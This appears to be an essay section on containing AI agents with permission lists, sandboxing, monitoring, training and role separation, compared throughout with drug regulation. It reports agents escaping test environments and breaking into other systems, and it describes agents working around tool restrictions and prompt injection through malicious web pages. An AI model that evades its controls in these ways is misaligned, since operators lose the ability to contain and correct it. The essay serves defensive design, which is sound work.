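Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, Reuters reported in December. Those cases bear on the control premise because the test environments were controls. Such failures have happened, but the reports don't show how often, because the companies haven't said how many runs went as planned.

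### Where the drug comparison breaks

Unlike a drug, an agent can plan around a restriction. If a pharmacist refuses to dispense oxycodone, the tablet stays on the shelf, but an agent that can't use the email tool may write code to send the message instead. The people who make, sell and take drugs do adapt, so the drug market as a whole resembles an agent more closely than any drug does. But they usually need months or years to find a substitute, while an agent may need seconds. That speed also lets engineers test a new restriction on the same agent a thousand times before release, which regulators can't do with a drug market.

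An agent's operator can also log every call and halt the agent, which the DEA can't do with a street sale. OpenAI says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent making two calls a second could make 70 more in that time, so an operator who relies on halting still needs a check before any irreversible action.

Drug law depends heavily on deterrence, and *RATION* points out that access rules for human employees do too. These rules assume that most people act in good faith, that audits and punishment discourage the rest, and that nobody can do very much very quickly. An agent works much faster than a person, and the prospect of punishment doesn't deter it. The company that runs the agent can still be deterred, so fines and liability may lead it to write a better list. But they can't replace the list the way criminal penalties partly replace physical controls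 on drugs.

### Narrow agents, general agents and other protections

A builder can make all four premises fairly convincing for a narrow agent. Suppose an agent only reads copies of invoices and proposes payments, and separate software pays known suppliers up to $1,000 each and $40,000 a day in total. The agent has no email, web access or command line. However badly it errs, the company overpays its suppliers by at most $40,000 a day and can ask for the money back.

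Formal proof is also more practical for a design like this. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives each agent a fixed role. It proves that an agent's output depends only on the information its role may see, and that calling the agent changes nothing by itself, since the agent only proposes an action. The proof is short because the design rules out any other behavior. The proof doesn't show that the proposals are wise, or that real software matches the design.

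A general-purpose agent needs tools for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Its list must either permit a lot, which weakens coverage and recognition, or refuse a lot, as happened on AgentDyn. *Bounded Agents* needed a separate action classifier, set of banned combinations and list of keywords for each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, and nobody can prepare these for every task an employee might think of. On the present evidence, a list alone can't contain a general-purpose agent and keep it useful.

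Isolation can make up for some of this by limiting what the agent can reach when the list is wrong. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a system that confines the code agents run and can tighten the limits while a program is running. It argues that a fixed policy isn't enough, because the safe limits often depend on facts that appear only during the work. The system still relies on the core of the operating system being secure, and it isn't designed to prevent leaks through covert channels.

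Monitoring helps with harm that builds up over several permitted actions, and it can show where the list is wrong. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps all its department's permissions while the software records every call it would have refused. A company could use this to find mistakes in a new list without interrupting anyone's work, though it wouldn't prevent harm in the meantime.

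Training reduces how often the agent attempts something harmful. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, which had strong safety training, and 0.5 percent when they added Progent. With Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, Progent reduced the rate from 4.8 to 0.3 percent. The combination is much better than either protection alone. But training doesn't limit how bad the harm can be, so a company shouldn't remove a spending limit because a model has behaved well.

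A company that needs general abilities can also divide the work between an agent that searches the web and one that handles money. If the first agent can send the second only a supplier's number and one of eight standard codes, a malicious web page can do very little to influence a payment. A person has to handle any task that doesn't fit this format, and the company will be tempted to add a free-text field.
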